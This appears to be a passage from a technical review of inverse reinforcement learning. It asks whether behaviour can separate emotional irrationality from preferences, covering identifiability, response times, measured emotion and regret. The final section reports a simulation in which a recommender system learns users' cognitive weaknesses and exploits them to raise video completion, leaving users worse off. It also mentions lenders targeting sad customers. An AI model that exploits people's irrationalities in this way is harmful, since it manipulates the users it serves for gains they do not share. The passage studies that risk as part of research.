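The present method could not estimate them from an ordinary quarrel, because its simulated people form one picture of the situation at the start of an episode and keep it to the end. Someone who reads an insult halfway through a conversation may suddenly stop noticing everything else. The observer would need a model in which the picture can change, perhaps with hidden conditions like those in models of lapses, and would have to list in advance everything the person might notice, including things that exist only in thought, such as next month's working relationship.

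The larger gap is that the method assumes a known reward. Banerjee and colleagues leave estimating rewards and attention together, and testing on human behaviour, to future work. A first study of emotion could keep the reward known by paying human drivers to reach a clear goal, and make some of them angry or anxious before they drive. If those drivers began to miss the minor hazards but not the major ones, researchers could build this measured effect into a model before trying to infer what an angry person wants.

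## What behaviour alone cannot separate

Even if an observer knew the exact probability of every action someone takes in every state, they could not work out the whole reward function from behaviour alone. If β is constant, the part they can't recover is mostly harmless. If β can vary from state to state, they also can't compare what is at stake in different states.

### What a constant β leaves open

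With n states and k actions, a reward function that scores each action in each state contains n × k numbers. The probabilities in a state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, which leaves n numbers open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed what those n numbers are. They consider a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, with a known constant noise level λ that plays the part of 1/β. The observer may pick any long-run value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function then fits the behaviour:

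R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved essentially the same result in 2002.

The observer can't separate the reward of an action from the value of the state it leads to. Someone who walks to a café every morning may enjoy the walk or the coffee. If the walk always ends at the café, the observer can shift reward between the walk and the coffee, adjusting for the discount, without changing any prediction.

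Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for the Boltzmann model, and showed that this ambiguity never affects how policies rank in the environment where the observer learned the reward. It matters once the environment changes. If the café starts to deliver, someone who likes coffee will stay at home, while someone who likes walking will still go out. Even if two rewards fitted the old behaviour equally well, a tiny change in the effects of actions can, in the worst case, leave them as far apart as Skalse and Abate's measure allows.

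If β is unknown, the overall scale of the reward is also undetermined. Behaviour depends on that scale in other models besides the Boltzmann formula. Skalse and Abate prove that if small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour, then behaviour must depend on the size of the reward, unless it ignores the reward altogether. If shrinking the reward never changed behaviour, the person would have to act as they would with a reward of zero, whatever the reward was.

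### A free β in every state

Now let β differ between states. Choose any positive number β′(s) for each state, and any number c(s), and define

Q′(s, a) = log π(a | s) / β′(s) + c(s)

The Bellman equation then gives the reward function that has these values:

R′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best Q′ in the next state)

Each reward function has only one set of Q values that satisfies the Bellman equation, so a person with reward R′ really does have the values Q′. If their rationality coefficient in state s is β′(s), the Boltzmann formula makes the probability of each action proportional to

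exp(β′(s) Q′(s, a)) = π(a | s) × exp(β′(s) c(s))

The last factor is the same for every action in the state, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The person therefore takes each action with the observed probability π(a | s). This holds for any positive β′(s), as long as every action has some chance of being taken. An observer who places no restriction on the reward can therefore learn nothing about β in any state.

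As before, behaviour leaves the n values c(s) undetermined. A state-dependent β adds the n values β′(s), but one of these is the overall scale, which was already undetermined when β was constant and unknown. Letting β vary by state therefore adds n − 1 undetermined numbers. With 100 states, the total rises from 101 to 200.

The 99 extra numbers are more harmful than the others because they change how much one state matters compared with another. Suppose a person receives insulting messages in the morning, when they are calm and wait 95% of the time, and in the afternoon, when they are angry and wait 62% of the time. The log-odds of waiting are about 3 in the morning and 0.5 in the afternoon. If the observer picks c(s) so that waiting is worth 0 in both states, R′ equals Q′, and the loss from an angry reply is the log-odds divided by β′(s).

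| Explanation | β′ in the morning | β′ in the afternoon | Loss from a morning reply | Loss from an afternoon reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoons are noisier | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The noise is constant | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Afternoons are far noisier | 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |

All three explanations reproduce the 95% and the 62%, and all three imply that waiting is better at both times of day. But suppose the person has written an angry reply in the morning and another in the afternoon, and an assistant can stop only one of them. Under the first explanation it doesn't matter which, under the second the assistant should stop the morning reply, and under the third it should stop the afternoon one. (The interchangeable weights in Lerner's model are a narrower case of the same problem.)

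### Less rational or less concerned

Multiplying every reward by a number multiplies every Q value by the same number. Provided the emotion lasts, a person with reward R and coefficient β(e) in emotion e therefore behaves like a person with reward β(e)R and a coefficient that is always 1. If β is lower in anger, we then cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an angry person is less rational or cares less about everything.

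If the emotion fades before the consequences arrive, the substitute reward needs a correction. Let e′ be the emotion at the next step and V(s′) the value of the best action there. The reward that reproduces the behaviour with a coefficient of 1 is

R′(s, e, a) = β(e) R(s, a) + γ × expected value of [(β(e) − β(e′)) V(s′)]

In the original example, where γ = 0.75, anger lowers β from 3 to 0.5. The table compares this account with two others that keep β at 3.

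| What anger does | β when angry | Satisfaction | Later damage | Q(reply) − Q(wait) | Angry replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the person less rational | 0.5 | 2 | −4 | −1 | 38% |
| Makes them care a sixth as much about everything, including the later damage | 3 | 0.33 | −0.67 | −0.17 | 38% |
| Makes replying more satisfying, while they count the damage in full | 3 | 2.83 | −4 | −0.17 | 38% |

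The last row shows the corrected reward for someone who knows they will have calmed down by the time the damage arrives. If their satisfaction fell to 0.33 while they still counted the damage in full, they would almost never reply. They have to enjoy replying more to match the behaviour of a less rational person, so the same 38% is consistent with either indifference or a stronger taste for retaliation.

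### The exclusion assumption

Observers usually choose between these accounts by making the exclusion assumption that emotion changes only the planner, so R(s, e, a) = R(s, a). If the same message produces log-odds of 3 in a calm person and 0.5 in an angry one, then under this assumption the difference cannot come from a change in what they want. In the Boltzmann model, β must therefore have fallen to a sixth of its calm value.

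The assumption removes a lot of freedom. Suppose the person faces five separate choices between two options, both when calm and when angry, and that β depends only on their mood. The observer can use the ten log-odds to estimate five reward differences and the ratio between the two βs. That leaves four checks on the model, because anger must shrink all five log-odds by the same factor. If anger shrinks the log-odds sixfold for choices about messages but doesn't change them for lunch orders, the model is wrong.

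However, this checks the whole model, so it can't test the exclusion assumption alone. Someone who cares a sixth as much about everything when angry would pass, even though their reward changes. A person could also fail without any change in what they want, because anger might bias their planning about messages but not about lunch. The opposite assumption, that emotion changes only the reward, can fit the same choices just as well.

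### Why simplicity does not settle it

The observer might hope to avoid such assumptions by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails.

Any reward function is provably compatible with any behaviour, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever reward function the planner is given. An assistant that knows only a person's behaviour also can't rule out a large shortfall by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

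Scientists often deal with this kind of freedom by giving simpler theories more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. They then give three very simple accounts of any policy:

- The person wants nothing and follows the policy anyway.
- At each moment, the person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it.
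- At each moment, the person wants to avoid what they do, and always picks what they want least.

Adding a few lines of code to the shortest program for a planner and reward that fit the behaviour can produce any of these three accounts. The added code runs the planner on the reward to get the policy, then builds the account from that policy. Each account is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one that fits the behaviour. In the first two accounts the person never makes a mistake, and in the third every action is a mistake, so none of them helps to identify the angry replies that the person didn't mean.

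If a planner and reward fit the behaviour, the same reward with its sign flipped also fits when paired with a planner that flips the sign back before using it. For example, someone who wants peace and usually keeps it behaves the same way as someone who wants a fight but usually fails to start one. For a single choice in the Boltzmann model, the reversal changes the signs of both β and the reward differences, so even requiring β to be positive is an assumption about the person.

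Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than the three simple ones. A sensible account has to specify, for instance, why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Human judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and people sometimes change them after hearing an argument.

One objection is that the sensible account could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if the brain really does contain something like wants and a planner. The three simple accounts would then be slightly longer, since they are built from the behaviour. This is a reasonable objection to the argument about the three simple accounts, but it does little to rule out the reversed account, which is almost exactly as complex as the sensible one. If each extra bit of program halves an account's prior probability,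 ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less probable. However, which of these two accounts is shorter can depend on the programming language.

People still often agree that somebody said something only out of anger. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. The exclusion assumption is one of them. Watching someone in more situations doesn't necessarily remove the need for normative assumptions, since a planner that fits any reward to the behaviour in one task can do so in every task.

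### Scale and taste

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with economists' models of repeated choice, where the same problem arises in a different form. These are random-utility models, in which a noise scale σ takes the place of 1/β and the person doesn't make mistakes. The random disturbance to each option's value is an extra reward that the person knows about and the observer doesn't. In these models, if σ rises with anger, rewards the observer can't see have more influence on the person's choices.

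The interpretation matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help. Take the angry person with β = 0.5, or σ = 2, who sends the reply 38% of the time. If the replies are mistakes that each cost 1, being able to send them costs the person 0.38 per message on average. If the person has unseen reasons, the expected value of having the choice is

σ log(Σ exp(Q/σ)) = 2 log(1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.95

Always waiting is worth 0 on average. An email program that blocked angry replies would therefore leave the person 0.38 better off per message on one reading and 0.95 worse off on the other, although both readings predict the same behaviour.

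Economists who study consumer and travel choices use "scale" for the overall size of a person's coefficients relative to the noise, and "taste" for what the person cares about. They disagree about whether a model can separate scale from taste when both vary between people. Suppose each extra minute of travel lowers one commuter's log-odds of taking the bus by 0.1, and each extra euro lowers them by 0.5. If both effects are half as large for a second commuter, that commuter may choose more erratically, or may care half as much about both time and money.

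Algebraically, a model that lets all of a person's coefficients rise and fall together already covers every difference in scale between people. Some economists make this point against others who fit a separate scale for each person. A modeller can still estimate scale by assuming that tastes follow a particular distribution, but the separation of scale from tastes then comes from that assumption. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel models, similarly notes that rescaling the reward can be equivalent to changing the noise scale.

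Choices do reveal how much a commuter values time relative to money. Both commuters would pay one euro to save five minutes, whatever the scale of their rewards. If a commuter would pay two euros for the same five minutes when angry, a change in scale can't explain the difference. If the ratio stays the same, the observer still doesn't know whether the angry commuter chooses less carefully or cares less about the outcome.

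### Rewards that change over time

If someone's behaviour changes for an hour after an insult, an observer can also explain this as a temporary change in what the person wants. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that vary over time while the noise stays fixed. With no limit on how the reward may vary, some sequence of rewards fits any sequence of policies that gives every action some chance, so a change in β can always be explained as a change in reward instead.

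Shehab and colleagues narrow down the possible rewards in two ways. The first is to look for the reward that switches least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending an interval for as long as a single reward can explain all the behaviour in it, then starting a new interval. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches. The second way is to look for rewards that combine as few underlying features as possible.

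Preferring explanations with few switches or few features is sensible if the noise is fixed, but neither preference can detect a change in β. Suppose someone answers 20 messages, each a separate choice, and is angry from the eighth to the twelfth. A model can fit this behaviour with fixed noise by switching the reward when the anger starts and again when it ends, or with a fixed reward by switching β at the same two points, so both explanations need two switches. Preferring few features doesn't separate them either, because a fall in β shrinks all the reward differences by the same factor, and reducing the weight in a single-feature reward has the same effect.

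### When the planner is known

Even an observer who knew exactly how anger affects planning might not learn enough about the reward. Suppose anger lowers the discount rate γ from 0.75 to 0.25, leaves β at 3, and the person sends the angry reply 95% of the time. The reply is then better than waiting by 1. Two rewards explain this equally well:

- The reply brings satisfaction worth 2 and later damage worth −4, and 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.
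- The reply brings satisfaction worth 1 and the person doesn't mind the damage at all.

With the calm discount rate of 0.75, the first reward makes waiting better by 1 and the second makes replying better by 1. If the observer sees only choices made in anger, and the damage always comes one step later, the observer cannot tell from them which reward is right.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove a general result that covers hyperbolic discounting. In nearly all environments that end after a limited number of steps, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies under exponential discounting at rate γ. The only exception is when the person discounts the first step by exactly γ.

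With hyperbolic discounting, it isn't obvious which behaviour counts as best. In one example, the rewards are −1 for joining a gym, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits, each one step after the last. A reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. Before the person joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they would rather go home. A person who sticks to the original plan exercises, one who doesn't foresee the change in preference joins and then goes home, and one who does foresee it never joins. An observer has to decide which of these three kinds of person they are watching before inferring any reward.

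### Which restrictions help

Few real models let the reward take any value in every state, and how much of this freedom remains in practice depends on how the model restricts the reward.

Making the reward simple is not enough to separate it from β if β can take any value in each state and every choice has two options. Suppose a walker chooses between two streets at each of 50 corners, and the reward depends only on traffic and crowds. The reward then has two weights, and there are 50 log-odds to fit. Any weights that favour the more popular street at every corner will fit perfectly, because the observer can set β(s) at each corner to match the log-odds there.

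With a third street, the observer can work out how bad crowds are relative to traffic. Suppose a corner has one quiet street, one street with a unit of traffic and one with a unit of crowds. The walker's log-odds of taking the quiet street are 0.5 against the street with traffic and 1.5 against the crowded one. Crowds are then three times as bad as traffic for the walker, whatever β is at that corner, because β multiplies both numbers. If the walker has the same weights everywhere, the same ratio holds across the whole town. The observer still has to assume that anger at the corner adds only noise and doesn't make crowds seem worse.

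Some models let the reward depend only on the state, not the action. Cao and colleagues show that an observer who knows the noise level, and knows it is constant, can recover such a reward up to an added constant if the actions lead to sufficiently different states. If β is free in every state, two actions are generally too few, because each state provides one log-odds but adds two unknowns, its value and its β. Three actions may be enough. A state-only reward suits a walker who cares about location better than someone who enjoys the act of sending an angry reply.

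Conventions and priors select an answer without supplying evidence for it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation constraint to pick one reward from the set that fits. This helps with calculation, but the other rewards in the set fit just as well. Similarly, if two explanations give every choice the same probability, a Bayesian observer's odds between them stay at their prior values, however many choices the observer sees.

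Restricting β can help more than restricting the reward. If β depends only on whether the person is calm or angry, the n − 1 extra unknowns reduce to one, the ratio between the two βs. Even a rough limit on that ratio can be enough to rank two actions without the exact value of either β. In the earlier email example, the log-odds of emailing over silence were 2 when the person was calm, and the log-odds of talking over silence were 1 when the person was angry. Talking is therefore worth more than emailing whenever the calm β is more than twice the angry one.

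## Evidence that can separate emotion from preference

An observer often has more evidence than one record of choices. The observer may see the person face the same choice in both moods, time their decisions, measure their emotions, or ask them about the choice afterwards. Each of these can help separate emotion from preference, but only with further assumptions.

### The same choice in both moods

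In the email example, the observer saw the person choose between emailing and silence only while calm (log-odds of 2), and between talking and silence only while angry (log-odds of 1). Suppose the observer now also sees the person choose between emailing and silence while angry (log-odds of 0.5).

If anger leaves the reward unchanged, the calm β must be four times the angry β, because the same difference in reward produces log-odds of 2 when calm and 0.5 when angry. The log-odds of talking over silence would then be 4 when calm. Talking is therefore worth twice as much as emailing, which is correct.

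The angry choices alone would give the same ratio, since β multiplies both 1 and 0.5. But they show only what the person wants when angry, and the observer needs the exclusion assumption to conclude that the person wants the same when calm. Suppose instead that β is 2 in both moods, talking is always worth 0.5, and anger cuts the value of emailing from 1 to 0.25. All three log-odds would be the same as before, but the person would prefer to email when calm.

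The person's choices between talking and silence while calm would separate these two explanations, because the log-odds would be 4 under the first and 1 under the second. These choices still wouldn't show whether an angry person is less rational or cares less about everything.

To distinguish angry log-odds of 1 from 0.5, the observer would also need about 145 angry choices of each kind, enough for a 95% interval around the difference to exclude zero. Few people have the same quarrel that often, and they would have to be about equally angry each time.

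### Different discount rates

If anger makes a person discount the future more, comparing their behaviour when angry and when calm can reveal more about the reward than either mood alone. Cao and colleagues consider two people who share a reward function but differ in their discount rates or in the effects of their actions. If the observer knows these differences, and the actions lead to sufficiently varied states, the two people's behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant. The same reasoning applies to one person in two moods.

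Take the person whose γ falls from 0.75 to 0.25 in anger while β stays at 3. When angry, they send the reply 95% of the time, so replying seems better by 1. When calm, they wait 95% of the time, so waiting seems better by 1. This gives two equations:

satisfaction − 0.25 × damage = 1

satisfaction − 0.75 × damage = −1

The only solution is a satisfaction of 2 and a damage of 4. The angry choices alone would also fit someone who didn't mind the damage at all.

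The inferred damage depends heavily on the assumed discount rates. An observer who thought γ under anger was 0.5 would infer a damage of 8. Cao and colleagues also assume that the noise level is known and is the same in both conditions. If anger had also halved β, the same behaviour would imply a damage of 6.

The discount rates in the two conditions must differ enough for the calculation to be stable. With rates of 0.25 and 0.75, an error of 0.1 in one of the estimated differences changes the inferred damage by 0.2. With rates of 0.70 and 0.75, the same error changes it by 2.

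Changing the effects of actions can help separate emotion from preference even if mood stays the same, as when the café starts to deliver. Cao and colleagues prove that a known deadline can also be enough, because a person with a constant reward behaves differently as time runs out. However, deadlines can be stressful, so β might change too.

### Less skilled demonstrators

The behavior of people who make mistakes can also narrow down the reward if the observer knows a limit on how much reward those mistakes lose, as in the method of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes both such a limit and that one person behaves optimally.

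Suppose a calm person always waits. If they are behaving optimally, waiting is at least as good as replying, but it could be better by any amount. Now suppose the same person always replies when angry, and the observer knows that they lose at most 0.5 in reward per message by doing so. Waiting must then be better by between 0 and 0.5.

The angry choices add no information if they match the calm ones, or if the limit on how much reward they lose is too loose. Poiani and colleagues also show that estimating the possible rewards takes at least as much data as with a single expert, and can take much more if the less skilled people behave randomly.

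Applying this to emotion means assuming that the calm person is right, and someone still has to set the limit on what anger costs.

### Response times

A person may choose badly because they decide too hastily or because they don't much care about the outcome. In a drift diffusion model, the two cases produce very different response times. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a version in which evidence builds up at an average rate v, the difference in value between the options, until it reaches a threshold of b or −b. The log-odds of the better option are 2bv, so choices reveal only the product of b and v. The average decision time is

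(b / v) × tanh(bv)

where tanh(bv) is the probability of choosing the better option minus the probability of choosing the worse one. With both the choices and the times, the observer can solve for b and v.

Suppose that when the person is calm, v is 1 and the log-odds of waiting are 3. Anger lowers the log-odds to 0.5. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| What anger does | Average decision time (calm = 1) |
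|---|---|
| Lowers the threshold to a sixth | 0.05 |
| Lowers the difference in value to a sixth | 1.6 |
| Makes the evidence noisier (six times the variance) | 0.27 |

A hasty person decides about twenty times faster than when calm, while someone who cares less takes longer.

In the third case, the observer goes wrong because the model assumes a standard amount of noise in the evidence. The observer would explain the times by a lower threshold and a fall in v from 1 to 0.41, and wrongly conclude that the person cared less. This is a realistic worry because Murphy and colleagues found that people accumulated evidence more variably when their pupils were larger. If anger slows the build-up of evidence without making it noisier, the times are exactly what they would be if the person cared less.

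Echenique and colleagues developed their method for a different problem, in which many anonymous people with different preferences label data for a language model. It estimates one shared threshold, mostly from the quickest responses, and then the average preference. They tested it on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. With 5,000 of those choices, the method's estimate of the average preference had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the average of separate estimates for each person, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for a method that ignored response times. A similarity of 1 means the same relative weights on money and delay. The gain was small, and the separate estimates came from choices alone.

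The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which is equivalent to assuming a shared β. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. An observer with mood labels could estimate one threshold for each mood, but would also have to allow for reading time, since an angry person might read the insult twice before starting to decide. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a fixed reading time but leave variable reading times to future work.

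*ResponseRank* (2025) treats faster answers as a sign of stronger preferences when training reward models, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also links faster answers to larger differences in reward. Under either method, a hasty answer could be counted as a strong preference.

### Response times without a full model

In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) make the weaker assumption that the value of each option fluctuates from moment to moment, and that people choose faster when the difference in value at that moment is larger.

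They show that an observer without response times cannot infer any preference from choices without assuming something about the shape of the noise. In their example, a person whose attitude to risk fluctuates chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of winning 20. The person takes the sure payment 60% of the time but prefers the lottery more strongly the other 40%, so the lottery has a slightly higher value on average.

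Response times can rule out this kind of asymmetry. If the person has chosen x at least as often as y within every time limit, then x's average value is at least as high as y's. For the insulting messages, the observer would check whether decisions to wait outnumber angry replies among choices made within one second, two seconds and so on.

This test works well if anger only lowers the threshold in a drift diffusion model. Choices to wait then outnumber angry replies within every time limit in both moods, and therefore in any mixture of them. If anger sometimes triggers a reflex, angry replies may outnumber choices to wait among the fastest responses, and the test gives no answer even if the person usually waits. If the reflex is frequent enough, angry replies could be the majority within every time limit, and the test would indicate that the person prefers to reply. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues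 note that impulsive tendencies complicate the interpretation of response times.

By also assuming that the noise is symmetric, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can rank two options that the person never compared directly. When a person picks the better of two options with probability p, the observer finds the time by which a share (1 − p)/p of those choices had been made. This time depends only on the true difference in value, however noisy the choices are, and a shorter time means a larger difference.

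In the email example, that share is 14% for emailing over silence and 37% for talking over silence. Suppose the fastest 14% of decisions to email took under two seconds, and the fastest 37% of decisions to talk took under one second. The observer can then conclude that talking is better than emailing without knowing either β. This inference requires the same relationship between value and speed in both moods. If anger also slowed every decision threefold, the one-second threshold would become three seconds, and the observer would wrongly rank emailing above talking.

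### Measured emotion

A rating, a heart-rate monitor or a camera can show when someone was angry without relying on their choices. The observer can then estimate a separate β for each mood, but still needs the exclusion assumption to attribute differences between moods to rationality.

Measurement errors make the moods look more alike than they are. Suppose half of the messages arrive in each mood, the true log-odds of waiting are 3 when calm and 0.5 when angry, and the measurement is wrong 20% of the time. The observer would see log-odds of 2.1 and 0.8, and conclude that anger cuts β to about two fifths of its calm value instead of a sixth. The measurement can also reflect the choice itself, as when pupils widen because two options are close in value. Measuring before the options appear avoids this.

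Emotions that follow an outcome can be direct evidence about the reward. In Terada, de Melo and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, the observer combines a player's choices with their facial expressions. In simplified form,

P(R | choice, expression) ∝ P(choice | R) × P(expression | R, outcome) × P(R)

Two players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each can cooperate or exploit the other. In the model, a player who cares about both players' winnings shows joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the other, while a selfish player does the reverse.

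In the angry message example, suppose that regret after sending the reply is four times as likely if the person wants peace as if they want a fight. With β = 1, the reply multiplies the odds that they want a fight by 2.7 and the regret divides those odds by 4, so together they slightly favour peace. Combining two pieces of evidence by multiplication is valid only if they are independent given the reward. An angry face during the reply would not be independent of the reply if the same anger caused both.

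Terada and colleagues compared their model with data from 711 people who had played 20 rounds against a partner with scripted choices and expressions. The model's estimate of how much the partner cared about others correlated at 0.36 with participants' final ratings of the partner's reputation. This is modest evidence about how people read each other, but it doesn't show that they read each other correctly. People can also fake expressions, especially if they know someone is using their expressions to infer what they want.

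### Inferring emotion from the same choices

If nobody measured the person's emotions, an observer might try to infer them. This becomes circular if the observer infers an emotion from a choice and then uses that emotion to decide how much that same choice counts as evidence of the person's preferences.

Suppose the person is calm (β = 3) for half of the messages and angry (β = 0.5) for the rest, and sends one angry reply. If they prefer waiting by 1, the chance that they were angry is 89%. If they prefer replying by 1, the chance is only 40%. An observer who already believes the person wants peace will infer anger, give the reply little weight and keep the original belief.

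The correct calculation averages over both moods, and with it the reply multiplies the odds that the person wants a fight by 3.7. Treating the inferred anger as a measured fact would give a factor of only 1.6.

Models that predict emotions often start from inferred preferences. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) study a game show in which two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. The model uses a player's choice to infer what the player wanted and expected. It then compares these with the outcome to predict the strength of 20 emotions, including envy, guilt and relief. Using these predictions as additional evidence about the player's preferences would count the same choice twice.

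Predicting anger from the insult instead of the reply avoids some of the circularity, because the insult comes before the reply. But how angry an insult makes someone depends on what they care about. In the game show, concern for fairness and reputation helped explain observers' predictions for nearly every emotion. The observer would need to learn such concerns from the person's other choices, preferably ones made while calm. Houlihan and colleagues say that they model how people predict others' emotions and that they do not test whether those predictions are accurate.

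Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, calculate emotions for a simulated driver who chooses actions by predicting their results. Valence is positive when the driver's prospects turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. Arousal is the driver's uncertainty about whether a collision will happen, which is greatest when the chance is 50%. When another car breaks the traffic rules, valence falls and arousal rises, a combination the researchers label anger.

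The simulated driver's arousal falls just before an unavoidable crash because the outcome is no longer uncertain. Schumann and colleagues find this counterintuitive and attribute it partly to the model leaving out uncertainty about injuries. They have not compared the model with human data. Emotion does not affect the simulated driver's behaviour. The model calculates valence and arousal from predictions that already guide the driver's actions, so these measures provide no independent evidence about what a driver wants.

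### Regret and stated judgements

The observer can also ask the person, or notice what they regret. *Normative assumptions* treats "expressed regret reflects what people really want" as one possible normative assumption, which an observer can build into the prior or apply as an extra update. Either way, Armstrong considers it part of the definition of the person's reward, because no observation could confirm it.

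Suppose someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. They say they are happy when they get the sword and unhappy when they get the iPhone. If we assume their regret is sincere, they want the sword. But we still can't tell whether they are rational. They might want to hide this preference but be so bad at getting what they want that they tell the truth by mistake.

Observing more behaviour helps once the assumption is in place. Someone who tries to get the sword and later says they wanted it seems rational, while someone who tries to avoid it and later says the same seems to be working against themselves. An account in which a person is rational about getting gifts but irrational about describing them is more complicated, so a preference for simple explanations counts against it. That preference could not help in Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility argument, which used behaviour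 without any such assumption.

However, people don't always mean the regret they express. Someone may pretend to like a present from a relative, or apologise for an angry message only to keep their job. A rule for when to believe them soon becomes complicated, which makes a simple explanation harder to identify. Armstrong suggests asking people whether their regret in particular situations was genuine, but the observer then has to trust those answers too. A commenter on his post points out that regret would reveal nothing if someone regretted every choice.

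When the person is asked also matters. They may later regret an angry reply because it was a mistake, or because they have forgotten how bad the insult felt. Asking both during and after the anger would reveal any disagreement, but the observer would still have to decide which judgement to trust.

Armstrong also warns against relying on regret alone. The resulting system could simply minimise regret, perhaps by keeping people from learning about better options they had missed. He therefore wants to balance regret against other normative assumptions.

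### Using the knowledge against people

Better evidence about when people are irrational could also make them easier to exploit. For example, a lender that knew sadness makes people want money immediately could advertise loans to customers who seemed sad. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their preferences, because it can exploit the irrationalities without giving anything of value in return.

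They simulated a system that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Five features of each video concern the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline. Another five concern tricks the user may be susceptible to, such as cliff-hangers. The chance that the user finishes the video is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user gains 10 − 100Δ_R² from watching, compared with 0 for doing something else.

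Suppose one video has Δ_R² = 0.2 and tricks that match the user's weaknesses perfectly. The user finishes it 82% of the time and loses 10. Another has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.6. The user finishes it 52% of the time but gains 5. A system optimized for video completion will recommend the first.

On average across 150 simulated users, a system that knew both their preferences and weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos and left them worse off by about 2.4 per video. A system that always picked the video the user would like best got them to finish 46%, but left them better off by about 3.

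In this simulation, information about cliff-hangers wouldn't harm users if the system's only goal were to recommend videos they would enjoy. The model also treats preferences and weaknesses symmetrically, so information about each was equally useful for getting people to finish videos. Information about weaknesses was worse for users at first because only their preferences affected how much they gained.

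Gorman and Armstrong conclude that AI systems should learn people's values directly instead of learning their biases and then inferring their values from behaviour. That would be safer if people could state their values reliably. But a system that learns from behaviour needs some model of people's mistakes, or it will treat the mistakes as preferences. Withholding information about people's biases from a system with a harmful goal may also protect them only temporarily. In the simulation, the system that initially knew only its users' preferences learned their weaknesses from what they watched, and its recommendations gradually became worse for them.
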